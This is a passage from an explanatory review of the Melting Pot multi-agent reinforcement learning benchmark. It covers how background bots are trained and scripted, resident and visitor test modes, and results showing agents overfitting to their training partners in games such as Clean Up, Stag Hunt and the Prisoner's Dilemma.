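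The gap between the visitors is much larger than the ratio of 5 to 3 in the simplified example. One likely reason is that the real game allows more than one meeting. In the 2021 version, the player who got less from a meeting had to leave the game for 200 of its 1,000 steps, while the other kept its items and could look for another partner. A visitor who defected on cooperators could therefore profit from many more meetings.

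### If everyone behaved alike

Leibo and colleagues consider the question behind the universalization test an important part of human moral psychology, at least in some cultures.

The test exposes different faults in different games. In Clean Up, a policy of always eating fails, and so does a policy of always cleaning, because then nobody eats the apples. In Territory, copies of an aggressive policy damage each other.

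Chicken in the Matrix shows why a successful visitor can fail this test. Players can choose hawk, the aggressive option, or dove, the peaceful one. Two doves get 3 points each. A hawk gets 5 points from meeting a dove, but two hawks get nothing. Always playing hawk would therefore work very well for a visitor in a group of doves, but it would be the worst policy for everyone to adopt.

A good universalization score also doesn't show that a policy can protect itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, copies of a policy that cooperates with everyone earn 3 points per meeting. Copies of a policy that cooperates only with its own kind earn the same, because they meet nobody else. The two policies' scores differ only when strangers who defect join.

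### The evolutionary reading

Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, interpret the two modes using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when individuals with more successful strategies leave more offspring or attract more imitators. In a typical problem, a few mutants with a different strategy appear in a population whose existing members, the residents, all use the same one. The population is stable if the mutants do worse than the residents and die out.

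The paper applies these ideas to agents based on large language models, which interact through text in a simulation framework called Concordia. It sets out three requirements for an agent's patterns of cooperation:

1. They should resist the emergence of non-cooperative strategies.
2. They should remain stable whenever possible.
3. They should change only to adopt better patterns of cooperation.

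Resident scenarios test the first requirement when the minority doesn't cooperate and the second when it does. Visitor scenarios with a cooperative majority test the third, because the focal agent may know a different way of cooperating and have to adopt the majority's. The contest that Smith and colleagues describe also included some uncooperative co-players to test the first requirement.

The comparison to invasion is useful for thinking about what the modes are for, but Melting Pot's main score, the focal per-capita return, doesn't measure resistance to invasion in the evolutionary sense. That resistance depends on whether residents earn more than invaders, and the score doesn't include the invaders' returns.

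Suppose that six focal residents meet two bots that always defect, with the same payoffs and one meeting per pair as before. If the residents cooperate with everyone, each earns 15 points over seven meetings, while each bot earns 6 × 5 + 1 = 31. Defection would then take over if strategies spread according to their success. If the residents instead cooperate with each other and defect on the bots, each resident earns 17 points and each bot earns 7, so defection would not take over. The focal return rises only from 15 to 17, even though the bots go from earning about twice as much as the residents to less than half as much.

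Researchers could check for this by comparing the focal players' returns with the bots'. However, Leibo and colleagues left the resident scenarios out of their analysis of the bots' returns because those scenarios had too few bots for a large enough sample. Each scenario also fixes the numbers of focal players and bots, so even a very successful invader can't spread.

The third requirement fits only some visitor scenarios. In Rationalizable Coordination in the Matrix, two players earn points if they have collected the same resource. Each gets 1 point for matching on resource A, 2 for B, and 3 for C. One scenario puts a single focal player among seven bots that collect A. The focal player should also collect A, because it gets nothing by holding out for C. It therefore scores higher by adopting a worse convention than the one its own population may have learned. This makes sense for a player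 who can't change the majority, but it isn't a move to better cooperation.

### How well the mode predicts scores

The 2023 contest provides some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores of eight submissions on the 51 hidden scenarios, 408 results in all. The model used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Its nine inputs covered the submission, which of the four games it was playing, and whether the scenario was in resident mode, was in visitor mode, required defense, or required flexibility.

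The visitor label was among the model's three most important features, along with the labels for Clean Up and Territory: Rooms. For all eight submissions, the model's mean squared error on results held back from training was less than half that of predicting the submission's average score. A team's average therefore leaves out a lot about how its agents will do in a particular scenario, and the mode supplies some of the missing information.

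A feature's importance shows how much the model relied on it, but not whether visitor scenarios had higher or lower scores, or whether being in the minority caused any difference in scores. The model had no direct information about what the bots did, so the visitor label's importance could partly reflect bot behaviour that was more common in visitor scenarios. The resident label's absence from the top three doesn't mean much either, because most scenarios that aren't in visitor mode are in resident mode, so either label adds little information to the other.

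## How are background bots made to behave in a chosen way?

Leibo and colleagues produce the bots for a scenario in three stages:

1. Specification: a designer decides what the bot should do and expresses this as a reward, sometimes with a short script as well.
2. Training: the bot learns by reinforcement learning, alongside other agents that the designer has chosen.
3. Quality control: the designer runs 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and rejects the new bot if it doesn't do what it should.

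### Rewarding events inside the game

Leibo and colleagues train the background bots with reinforcement learning, but give them an easier problem than the focal agents face. They do this to respond to a concern that using reinforcement learning to build tests for reinforcement learning seems circular. If an algorithm can't learn to play a game well, it is unclear how it could produce useful co-players for that game.

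A focal agent normally learns from pictures of its surroundings and the game's own reward. A bot's designer has access to the program that runs the game, which emits an *event* whenever players affect one another or the world, for example when one player zaps another or eats an apple. Events can also depend on which players were involved and where the event happened. The designer can attach a reward to any event. A reward that exists only to train a bot is a *pseudo-reward*.

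In Clean Up, for example, an agent that learns only from the apples it eats has to discover that cleaning the river makes more apples grow later, and it benefits only if others don't eat them first. A bot that gets a point each time it removes some pollution is rewarded immediately, no matter who eats the apples.

The bot receives the pseudo-reward only during training. It sees the same kind of picture as any other player, and once its network is fixed, it keeps behaving the same way even though it is no longer rewarded for doing so.

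### Some real pseudo-rewards

In Capture the Flag, two teams of four try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. Players who act at random rarely manage this, so an agent that learns only from captures has very little to learn from at first. Leibo and colleagues trained the bots for this game with rewards for the intermediate steps:

| Event | Pseudo-reward |
|---|---|
| Zapping an opponent | 1 |
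| Zapping the opponent who carries the flag | 2 |
| Returning the team's own dropped flag | 3 |
| Picking up the opposing team's flag | 5 |
| Capturing the opposing team's flag | 25 |
| The opposing team captures the flag | −25 |

Picking up a flag and bringing it home is worth 30 points, as much as 30 ordinary zaps, so the bots have a reason to fight from the start and a stronger reason to go for the flag once they can. Agapiou and colleagues kept the same values in version 2.0 and published them as settings that anyone can switch on when training agents, including focal agents. The cooking games have a similar optional pseudo-reward. Agapiou and colleagues left it off when they trained their own focal agents, and they give this as the reason for the very low scores.

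A pseudo-reward can also change a bot's style of play. In King of the Hill, a team controls the hill, the center of the map, when it has painted at least 80% of it in the team's color. Every team member normally gets 1 point for each step in which the team has control. Under an alternative scheme called "zap while in control", a bot gets 1 point only if its team controls the hill and the bot has just zapped an opponent out of the game.

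The bots trained on the normal reward spend most of their time near the hill. Leibo and colleagues trained others with the V-MPO algorithm on the alternative scheme, and these learned "spawn camping", which means waiting at the opposing team's base and zapping players as they enter the game. Nobody had specified this tactic step by step. The bots learned it because, under this scheme, a team that already controls the hill earns more by going where the opponents appear. If the focal players slip past and run straight to the hill, the bots have to abandon their position and come back to defend it.

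In the rock-paper-scissors games, pseudo-rewards produced bots that each specialize in collecting rock, paper or scissors. A player's strategy is the mix of items it carries, so a bot can play rock more or less strongly. Every player starts with one item of each kind. A bot that picks up one rock has two rocks among four items and plays rock with a weight of 50%, while a bot that picks up five has six rocks among eight items and a weight of 75%.

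Agapiou and colleagues varied this commitment in version 2.0, where some bots aim to collect five items before an encounter and others aim for three or only one. Under the 2.0 payoffs, pure paper wins 10 points from pure rock. A focal player who has recognized a rock specialist and picked up five papers gets about 3.9 points if the bot is strongly committed and about 1.6 if it is weakly committed.

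Designers can also leave something out of the reward or add a penalty. In the 2021 version of Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, the bots got rewards for food from only one of the two cycles of reactions, and for generating new energy, so they learned to run that cycle and ignore the other. In Commons Harvest: Open, bots in version 2.0 lost points whenever they chose to zap. They became pacifists, but they still overharvested the apples, since nothing in their reward discouraged it. (A penalty for crossing the middle of a room also produced the "good partner" bots in Commons Harvest: Partnership.)

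### Puppets

Some behaviours are hard to get from a single reward, especially when they depend on what other players have done. For these, Leibo and colleagues use a bot they call a *puppet*, which combines a network trained to carry out several simple behaviours with a short hand-written script that switches between them. The design is based on Feudal Networks, in which one part of a network sets goals for another, but in a puppet the script sets the goals.

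The puppet's network processes pictures in the same way as the agents under test and has the same kind of memory, an LSTM. The current goal affects its actions as follows:

1. The goal enters the network as a *one-hot vector* **g**, a list of zeros with a single one. With two goals, cleaning could be (1, 0) and eating (0, 1).
2. The network converts **g** into another list of numbers, the *embedding* **e**, whose values it learns during training.
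3. The embedding goes into the LSTM as an extra input, so what the network does with a picture can depend on the goal.
4. The network outputs several component policies. Each one, written $\pi_z(a \mid x)$, gives a probability for every action *a* when the bot has observed *x*.
5. The *softmax* function turns the embedding into positive weights that add up to 1, and the bot acts on the weighted average of the component policies:

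$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_z \alpha_z \, \pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha_z = \frac{\exp(e_z)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

Suppose there are two component policies, and training has produced the embedding (2, 0) for cleaning and (−1, 1) for eating. The softmax weights are then about 0.88 and 0.12 for cleaning, and 0.12 and 0.88 for eating. If the bot stands at the river and the two component policies would fire the cleaning beam with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the bot fires it with a probability of about 0.8 when its goal is to clean and about 0.2 when its goal is to eat. (To keep the example simple, it ignores the goal's effect through the LSTM, which could widen the gap.)

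The network learns the embedding, and with it the weights, without the designer assigning a component policy to each goal. Two goals that need similar movements can therefore share a component policy.

During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the bot earns rewards for following the current goal. It therefore practices switching tasks mid-episode, for example when it is deep in the orchard and the goal changes to cleaning. In version 2.0, each goal has its own value function, which estimates how much reward the bot can expect. A bot next to a dirty river can expect more reward if its goal is to clean than if its goal is to eat, so a single estimate for both goals would be misleading. Each goal also has its own PopArt module, which puts rewards of different sizes on a common scale.

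The script consists of rules of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour". The same events can serve as rewards in training and as conditions in the script, which still uses them during the test. A puppet in the orchard can therefore react to an event at the river that is outside its view, while a focal player has to go to the river to see it.

In its guide to adding scenarios, Google DeepMind asks contributors to register an ordinary bot by naming its trained network. For a puppet, they name a script, called a "puppeteer", and its settings. They can make another bot by reusing the script with a different threshold or timing. The guide lets contributors pretrain their bots however they like.

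### A conditional cooperator from start to finish

One of the puppets in Clean Up is a *conditional cooperator*, which cleans the river only if enough other players are cleaning it. Leibo and colleagues also call it a reciprocator.

This specification is hard to meet with a single reward. A reward for cleaning would produce a bot that always cleans, and a reward for eating apples would produce a free rider. The designer could reward cleaning only while others clean, but then the bot would have to learn to count cleaners from images that often don't show them. With a puppet, the network has to learn only how to clean and how to eat, because the script counts the cleaners.

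The designer therefore trains the bot on two goals. It receives a pseudo-reward for removing pollution while the first is active and for eating apples while the second is active. The goals alternate at random, whether or not anyone else is cleaning, so at this stage the bot has no conditional behaviour.

In outline, the script counts how many other players are cleaning. If the count is at least a threshold *k*, the script sets the bot's goal to cleaning, and otherwise to eating. The game can supply this count directly. *Clean Up*, the documentation of a version of the game for another software library, lists the number of other players who cleaned in the current step among the game's observations.

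Quality control then needs co-players whose behaviour is known. With *k* = 2, for example, the bot should eat when it plays with free riders or only one reliable cleaner, and clean when it plays with two reliable cleaners.

This simple rule can create difficult problems for the focal players. In one 2021 scenario, five of them share the river with two bots that each clean only when at least two other players are cleaning. Two focal players have to clean to get the bots started. Each bot then counts the other bot as a cleaner, so one of the two focal players can leave to eat. If the last focal player leaves too, each bot sees only one other cleaner and stops, and two focal players have to come back to restart them.

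With six focal players and one such bot, there is no perfect solution. Two cleaners are best for the river, but the bot joins only when two focal players are already cleaning, which makes three. A focal agent that has learned to return to the apples whenever more than two players are cleaning then leaves. The bot now sees only one other cleaner and leaves too, and the remaining player can't keep the river clean enough alone. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the focal players should accept one more cleaner than the river needs.

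Agapiou and colleagues raised the thresholds for version 2.0 and added a "nice" reciprocator, which starts by cleaning and continues for at least 200 steps whatever the others do. In another new scenario, two focal players visit five bots that each clean only when at least three others do. According to the description, at least three individuals have to clean once at the beginning, and the bots then continue because each sees four others cleaning. Two focal players couldn't get the bots started, even if they cooperated perfectly, unless a bot happens to clean unprompted or the actual script differs from the description.

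### Turn-takers and bots that retaliate

A scripted bot can follow a clock and ignore the other players, as the *turn-takers* in Clean Up do. In the 2021 version, four of them clean for 250 steps, eat for 250 steps, and repeat this until the 1,000-step episode ends. The three focal players do best by cleaning while the bots eat and eating while the bots clean.

This scenario has two versions, each exposing a different weakness. If the bots clean first, an agent that chooses its role in the opening steps will settle in the orchard, leaving nobody at the river when the bots switch to eating. If the bots eat first, an agent that permanently stops cooperating after being let down once will never start to clean. In both cases, the agent assumes too early that the bots' behaviour will stay the same.

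In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *grim reciprocators* cooperate until other players have defected on them a set number of times, then try to defect in every encounter until the episode ends. They do this to everyone they meet, not just the player who defected. Their defections make other bots of the same kind switch too, so a few defections by a visitor can end cooperation in the whole group.

Leibo and colleagues thought the best approach to these bots was probably to cooperate until shortly before the end, then defect when the bots had no time left to retaliate. Agents could time this because episodes always lasted exactly 1,000 steps. In version 2.0, games of this type continue past step 1,000, with a 10% chance of ending after each further 100 steps. The average episode therefore lasts about 2,000 steps, and an agent can't know which encounter will be its last.

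Version 2.0 also has bots that retaliate only temporarily. In Coins, two players collect coins in two colors, one color for each player. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. A harsh reciprocator leaves coins of the focal player's color alone until the focal player takes one coin of the bot's color, then takes coins of both colors for 100 steps. A generous reciprocator retaliates for 150 steps, but only after the focal player takes three coins of the bot's color within 150 steps.

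In two further scenarios, the bot is spiteful at first, preferring the focal player's coins even to its own disadvantage, and then takes coins of both colors. Other puppets in version 2.0 copy their partner's last move, or exploit the focal player at first and cooperate only after being punished. They are useful for distinguishing agents that would score the same with a partner that always cooperates.

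The numbers in these scripts changed between the two versions, sometimes under the same name:

| Bot | 2021 version | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator in Clean Up | Cleans if at least 1 other does | Cleans if at least 2 others do |
| "Suspicious" reciprocator in Clean Up | Cleans if at least 2 others do | Cleans if at least 3 others do |
| Turn-taker in Clean Up | Switches every 250 steps | Switches every 200 steps |
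| Grim reciprocator in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Retaliates after 1 or 2 defections | Retaliates after 1, 2 or 3 defections |

An ordinary reciprocator in version 2.0 is thus as demanding as a suspicious one from 2021. A population with exactly one reliable cleaner would satisfy the older ordinary reciprocator but not the newer one, so researchers who compare results need to say which version they used.

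### Choosing who the bots train with

During training, the designer can also shape a bot's behaviour by choosing which agents it trains with, without giving the bot a pseudo-reward of its own. Leibo and colleagues made the aggressive bots in the Territory games this way. They rewarded some agents for zapping and trained other agents alongside them on the game's normal reward. The second group, which became the bots in the scenarios, grew fairly aggressive but remained mainly interested in claiming territory. Bots rewarded directly for zapping might have fought for the sake of fighting and neglected the walls that earn points in the real game. Agapiou and colleagues used the same method in version 2.0, and also for the bots in Commons Harvest: Open that are quick to zap others.

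Training beside specialists also produces *gullible* bots. In rock-paper-scissors, these bots learned to get the most reward from opponents that always play rock, always paper or always scissors. They watch what an opponent collects and then collect whatever beats it. This works well if the opponent keeps to its first choice, as the specialists always did. A focal player can therefore pretend to go for rock, wait for the bot to collect paper, and then collect scissors.

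Other games also have gullible bots. In Chicken, the bots trained with agents that mostly play hawk or mostly play dove, and learned to seek out players who collect dove items and play hawk against them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the bots prefer partners they have seen collecting cooperative items. Leibo and colleagues suggest that focal players should make these bots expect defection, so that the bots leave them alone and the focal players can cooperate with each other.

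Gullible bots learned how to respond to others from pictures and the game's own reward, whereas puppets respond according to rules that a person wrote. A gullible bot reacts to what it sees, but the designer has less control over how reliably it does so. Agapiou and colleagues describe the gullible rock-paper-scissors bots in version 2.0 as weak opponents.

A designer can also train more bots than a scenario needs and choose among them. For the version 2.0 scenarios of Allelopathic Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues chose bots that planted more green berries, or more red ones, than the others in a wider set. This requires no special reward, but it can only find behaviour that training has already produced. The bots' preference is also only relative, so a bot that plants more green berries than the others can still plant some red ones.

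The same training run can supply bots of different skill levels. In several cooking games, the "skilled chef" and the "semi-skilled apprentice" come from the same background population, but the apprentice was saved earlier in training. Some bots do nothing, so they need no training.

### Why some of the training partners never appear in a test

Like focal agents, bots are tested with players they have never trained with. A rock specialist that has trained only with other specialists may never have faced an opponent that changes strategy, runs away or blocks its path to the rocks. If it gets stuck or wanders about when it meets one, the scenario no longer tests how focal players deal with a rock specialist.

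Leibo and colleagues therefore add partners that are likely to behave like the future focal agents. In the two-player rock-paper-scissors game, they trained the three kinds of specialist alongside "free" bots, which received the game's true reward and could develop any strategy that increased it. Such partners give the specialists experience with ordinary players and usually don't appear in the final scenario.

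How well this works depends on how closely the free bots resemble the agents that researchers will test. The resemblance is probably close for the agents in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, which learned from the same reward and in some cases with the same algorithm. It is less certain for an agent trained by a different method or partly programmed by hand, which might put a bot in a situation that no free bot ever created. Puppets have the same problem even though they follow a script, because the script only sets the goal and the network still has to carry it out.

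### What 10 to 30 episodes can establish

In the last stage, a candidate bot plays 10 to 30 episodes with other bots whose policies are fixed. Usually, some of these bots trained with the candidate and others trained separately. Leibo and colleagues check that a bot trained to bring about a certain event does so, and reject it if it doesn't.

Ten episodes are enough to catch a bot that has failed to learn its task. A bot trained to clean the river, for example, has many chances to clean in each episode, so ten will show whether it usually does. Testing the bot with partners from separate training runs also gives some evidence that it doesn't depend on the partners it trained with.

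Rare failures are harder to detect. A bot that gets stuck in one episode out of ten on average has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through 10 episodes without getting stuck, and about a 4% chance of getting through 30. At the 95% confidence level, the failure rate of a bot with no failures in 30 episodes could still be as high as almost 10%, and with no failures in 10 episodes it could be as high as about 26%.

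Bots that pass don't always behave exactly as intended. In the scenario descriptions, Leibo and colleagues write that some bots "mostly" play hawk or dove, and that others harvest sustainably but not with perfect consistency. One partner in version 2.0 is officially described as "imperfectly copying". Some inconsistency does little harm, since human co-players aren't perfectly consistent either, but it matters if a single slip changes the rest of the episode. For example, a grim reciprocator that accidentally collects the wrong items can provoke all the others to retaliate.

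The check also can't show that a scenario rewards the response its designers intended. In the 2021 Prisoner's Dilemma, the grim reciprocators that tolerate one defection should lower the scores of agents that defect repeatedly. But selfish A3C agents earned 52.3 points when placed alone among seven of these bots, while prosocial A3C agents earned 8.7. When each population played without bots, the prosocial agents earned far more than the selfish ones, which suggests that the prosocial agents mostly cooperated and the selfish ones mostly defected.

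The bots may have retaliated exactly as scripted. Each of the seven retaliates only after two defections, and a defector gets 4 points from a cooperator, so a visitor could collect up to 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 points before all of them were retaliating. A designer who checks only whether the bots retaliate after the second defection would find nothing wrong. To find out whether the retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile, the designer has to run defectors and cooperators in the finished scenario and compare their scores.

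## What do held-out bots reveal that training scores hide?

Agents that do well with their training partners often lose most of their reward when bots join them. In DeepMind's first experiments with the suite, in 2021, this happened with every algorithm in at least one game. But a low score among bots doesn't always mean agents have overfitted to each other, because some never learned the game.

### The 2021 experiments

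Leibo and colleagues compared OPRE with A3C, a well-established general method, and V-MPO, a newer one that had done very well on single-agent benchmarks. With each algorithm, they trained one selfish population in each of the 21 substrates and one prosocial population in each substrate that was not zero-sum. Every agent trained for one billion steps.

Returns in different scenarios aren't directly comparable, so Leibo and colleagues added two reference points. The *random agent* ignores what it sees and picks actions at random. An *exploiter* is an A3C agent trained directly on one test scenario for up to a billion steps. They then put all returns in a scenario on a common scale:

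$$\text{performance score} = \frac{\text{return} - \text{lowest return}}{\text{highest return} - \text{lowest return}}$$

The random agent usually gets 0 and the exploiter usually gets 1, although in some scenarios even the exploiter fails. An exploiter has trained with the bots, so comparing its score with those of agents meeting them for the first time isn't fair. Its return is a useful estimate of how much reward was available.

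### Cooperators among strangers

Commons Harvest: Open has the simplest reversal. In training, the three prosocial populations earned between 51.2 and 65.7 points per player, while the selfish ones earned about 16. The random agent earned 30.0, presumably because it left more apples to regrow. When two bots that overharvest and zap other players joined, the prosocial agents' returns fell to between 16.4 and 24.5. With six such bots, they fell to between 5.5 and 13.4, below all three selfish populations, which still earned about 16.

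In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 in training but only 6.3 when two of the eight players were bots that defect. Five of each focal player's seven possible partners were still familiar, so if the agents had lost only the return from meetings with the bots, they would have kept about 5/7 of their total, or 14.3. The rest of the loss may come from the time the loser of a meeting spends out of the game, when a cooperator misses meetings with other cooperators. The selfish A3C agents earned 7.1 in training and 7.4 with the bots, so they had little cooperation to lose.

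Leibo and colleagues chose Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky as their examples of overfitting. In a stag hunt, players do best when both hunt stag. A player who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare earns a smaller reward whatever the other player does. The table gives the returns for two of the algorithms.

| Game and co-players | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C | Selfish OPRE | Prosocial OPRE | Exploiter | Random |
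|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training partners | 29.8 | 26.0 | 29.5 | 41.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Stag Hunt, seven hare hunters | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 54.4 | 1.3 |
| Stag Hunt, seven stag hunters | 34.2 | 20.9 | 34.1 | 16.4 | 65.9 | 2.7 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, training partners | 10.8 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 10.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, first scenario | 8.3 | 1.9 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 14.9 | 0.1 |

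The prosocial OPRE agents had the best training score in Stag Hunt, but among hare hunters their performance score was about 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the selfish version. In Bach or Stravinsky, the selfish and prosocial versions had almost the same training scores, but one earned four or five times as much as the other with bots.

According to Leibo and colleagues, defectors could exploit the prosocial agents in the test because the agents had never met a defector in training and had learned only to cooperate. This fits the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't be the whole explanation for Stag Hunt. If the agents' only fault had been hunting stag with the wrong partners, seven stag hunters would have been ideal partners. Yet the prosocial OPRE agents earned 16.4 with them, compared with 41.6 among themselves. The explanation also doesn't fit Bach or Stravinsky well, because that game doesn't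 really have defectors. Both players lose if they fail to match.

The shared reward itself may also be a cause. An agent trained on the group's average gets credit for what the other seven players earn, so it can become a "lazy agent" that leaves the work to others. Leibo and colleagues cite this problem as one reason prosocial training is difficult. Uneven effort among agents would do little harm to the average in training, but a lone visitor's score depends entirely on what that visitor earns.

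### Selfish agents overfit too

In Territory: Rooms, selfish A3C agents earned 236.3 in training and 186.4 when one aggressive bot joined eight of them. A single A3C agent among eight such bots earned 27.3, the best result of the six populations. The exploiter earned 273.4, more than any population earned in training, so a much higher score was possible in this scenario. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a visitor should wait for its neighbors to fight and then claim the territory of the players removed. Agents that have settled into a peaceful division of the map get no practice at this.

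Clashing habits are clearest in Rationalizable Coordination, where matching on resource C gives the highest reward. Selfish A3C agents scored 12.6 in training. A single agent placed among seven bots that collect C scored 6.0, compared with 8.7 for the exploiter. Among seven bots that collect B, it scored only 1.3, compared with 6.4 for the exploiter. The agents had probably learned to collect C rather than to watch what others collect, and the two habits looked the same in training.

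### What copies of one agent revealed

The universalization test revealed a fault that mostly did not appear in the other tests. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, the OPRE agents, some of which had specialized, earned 237.9 in training and between 138.6 and 177.6 with the various bots, but only 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same agent. Leibo and colleagues single out OPRE, but V-MPO agents had much the same problem, earning 185.6 in training and 6.9 when every player was a copy.

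Something similar seems to have happened in Clean Up:

| Prosocial population | Training | Copies of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| A3C | 36.9 | 20.9 |
| OPRE | 72.8 | 16.7 |
| V-MPO | 188.6 | 13.5 |

The order is exactly reversed, perhaps because the populations that did best in training relied most on a fixed division of labour.

A population can also pass this test and still fail with unfamiliar co-players. In Commons Harvest: Open, copies of a prosocial V-MPO agent earned 65.9, as much as the population did in training, but the same population earned only 13.4 with six greedy bots. Playing with copies doesn't expose this weakness because a considerate agent's copies are considerate too.

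### Failing to generalize and failing to learn

In Collaborative Cooking, all six populations earned 0.0 in training, the same as agents acting at random. They hadn't learned to cook, so there was no skill for unfamiliar partners to disrupt. The test scores alone could suggest that they had learned. In one scenario of the Impassable kitchen, where a counter separates the players, selfish A3C agents earned 211.7, but the random agent earned 198.6, so the bots must have done nearly all the cooking. V-MPO agents earned only 125.0, perhaps because they got in the way. Agapiou and colleagues found the same pattern in version 2.0, where the random agent beat every trained agent in one type of cooking scenario by staying out of the bots' way.

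The selfish agents in Clean Up learned to harvest apples but not to keep the river clean. They earned 0.0 in training because the river filled with pollution, and Leibo and colleagues concluded that only the prosocial populations had learned policies significantly better than random in this game. But with bots that cleaned for them, selfish OPRE agents collected 330.6 apples each, more than the 290.7 of the prosocial OPRE agents. Training scores had already shown the selfish agents' failure to clean, but hid their ability to harvest because they never had a clean river.

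Researchers can separate these cases by first comparing the training score with the random agent's score. If the two are similar, the agents may not have learned the game. If the training score is much higher, but the test score is close to random and an exploiter does well, the agents have probably failed to generalize.

This check doesn't work in zero-sum games, where the training score is always zero, but testing with held-out bots can still reveal large differences in skill. In King of the Hill, against a team of bots trained with V-MPO, the A3C agents scored −969.5 over 1,000 steps, which means the bots held the hill almost the whole time. The OPRE agents scored −978.2, while the V-MPO agents scored −3.2, close to a draw. The test doesn't establish why A3C and OPRE lost, but their scores were close to the random agent's −990.4, which suggests they had learned little that was useful against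 competent opponents.

### What changed in Melting Pot 2.0

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison on the new substrates and scenarios, this time with three training runs per algorithm and substrate. In 2021 V-MPO had the best average, followed by OPRE and A3C, but in 2022 A3C, renamed ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE.

Agapiou and colleagues' main hypothesis is that ACB benefited from PopArt, the reward-scaling module that the puppets also use. In 2021 only V-MPO had PopArt, so V-MPO's lead may have come from that module rather than from its learning rule. This is plausible, but OPRE also gained PopArt and still dropped to last place. The hardware, the algorithms' settings and the scenarios had changed as well, so the two rankings don't isolate the effect of PopArt. They present the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods achieve, and say that they didn't tune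 each algorithm carefully.

Prosocial agents again did worse on average than selfish ones, but they did best in several games, including Clean Up, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Stag Hunt had been a prime example of their weakness a year earlier. The choice of bots may explain part of this change. In 2021, one of the three Stag Hunt scenarios required a visitor to hunt hare instead of stag, compared with one of eight in the eight-player game of version 2.0. Several of the new scenarios have bots that hunt stag until another player defects, which favors agents that always cooperate. But prosocial agents had also trailed among stag-hunting bots in 2021, so the training may have improved too.

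The averages also hide some failures. In Coins, all the trained agents had high performance scores, but only because the random agent's return was far below zero. When Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate. They also write that agents "failed to generalize at all" in Collaborative Cooking, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. For the cooking games, this description is misleading if the agents never learned to cook.

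A final score can't show whether agents would have done better with unfamiliar co-players if training had stopped earlier. Agapiou and colleagues therefore saved copies of each population at intervals during training, tested them in every scenario, and plotted the results next to the training returns. If the test return falls while the training return keeps rising, the agents are adapting to each other in ways that make them do worse with unfamiliar co-players. If both returns stay near the random agent's level, it is more likely that the agents failed to learn.

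Agents can get better with unfamiliar partners as they train. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained agents alongside saved copies of their past policies, sorted by training return so that each agent met partners of varying skill. In Stag Hunt, the return with unfamiliar stag hunters rose during training to about 14, roughly the highest training return of any saved policy.

### Results since then

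Qiu and colleagues report an average improvement of up to about 402% over MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent algorithm, across six scenarios. That figure may be less impressive than it sounds, since standard methods scored poorly in several of these scenarios, and even a small gain over a low score is a large percentage. They also found that agents that did badly in training performed poorly, or even randomly, in the test. Agents had to learn the game well to generalize, but learning it well was not enough.

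Training with past policies prepares an agent only for behavior that has already come up. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Distillation*, give the example of agents that have all learned to play dove in Chicken and then meet strangers who play hawk. Their method, which follows Melting Pot's split between training and test, alternates between artificial partners that imitate the agents' past policies and partners that learn to act differently from them. They report that it generalizes better than their comparison methods in cooperative, competitive and mixed games.

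The most recent scores with official bots come from October 2026. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* introduces PIP, a method in which an agent estimates where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next. In Coop Mining, a player can mine iron alone for 1 point, or two players can earn 8 points each by mining the same piece of gold within three steps of each other. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of three bots: a cooperator, a defector and a mixed type.

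| Method | Mean return over 300 episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PIP | 213.5 | 11.2 |
| GAMMA | 171.3 | 5.2 |
| GOAT | 153.1 | 5.2 |

GAMMA and GOAT train agents with partners generated by a neural network, and GOAT also searches for especially difficult partners. PIP uses generated partners too, and scored about 25% higher than GAMMA.

These results show which method did best on average across the three bots, but not how much any method's score fell with unfamiliar partners, because there are no self-play scores for comparison. To save memory, the researchers also trained PIP on a map of 16 by 16 squares and tested it on the original 27 by 27 map, so part of any loss could come from the larger map. The mean also combines scores with three very different partners. An agent could reach 213.5 by earning about that much with each bot, or by earning 600 with the cooperator and about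 20 with each of the others.

Because an average can hide an agent's worst scenario, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) report both in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*. They also measure the agent's *regret*, the highest return any policy could achieve in a scenario minus the return the agent gets. Their method gives more weight in training to the partners with whom the agent does worst. In tests that included a Melting Pot cooking task, agents trained this way were more robust than those trained through self-play or with a fixed, even mix of partners.

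An agent can have an acceptable average score and still do very badly with its worst partner. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with unfamiliar partners in *Overcooked* and other cooperative games, using its own partners rather than Melting Pot's bots. In *Overcooked* and one other game, agents trained through self-play earned nothing with their worst partners. In *Overcooked*, these agents had mostly learned to fetch onions and almost never put them in the pot.

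## Are the bots varied enough to test generalization?

Melting Pot's bots vary a lot between games, but within one game they cover only a few kinds of behaviour, and several of these call for much the same response from the focal players. A good average score in a single game is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agents can handle unfamiliar co-players in general.

### What variety should mean

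Test bots are usefully varied if agents have to respond to them in different ways. In Coins, one bot grabs every coin and another leaves the focal player's coins alone, but Agapiou and colleagues note that the focal player earns the most against either by taking every coin, whatever its color. An agent that knows only how to grab coins passes both tests, so the second test adds almost nothing to the first.

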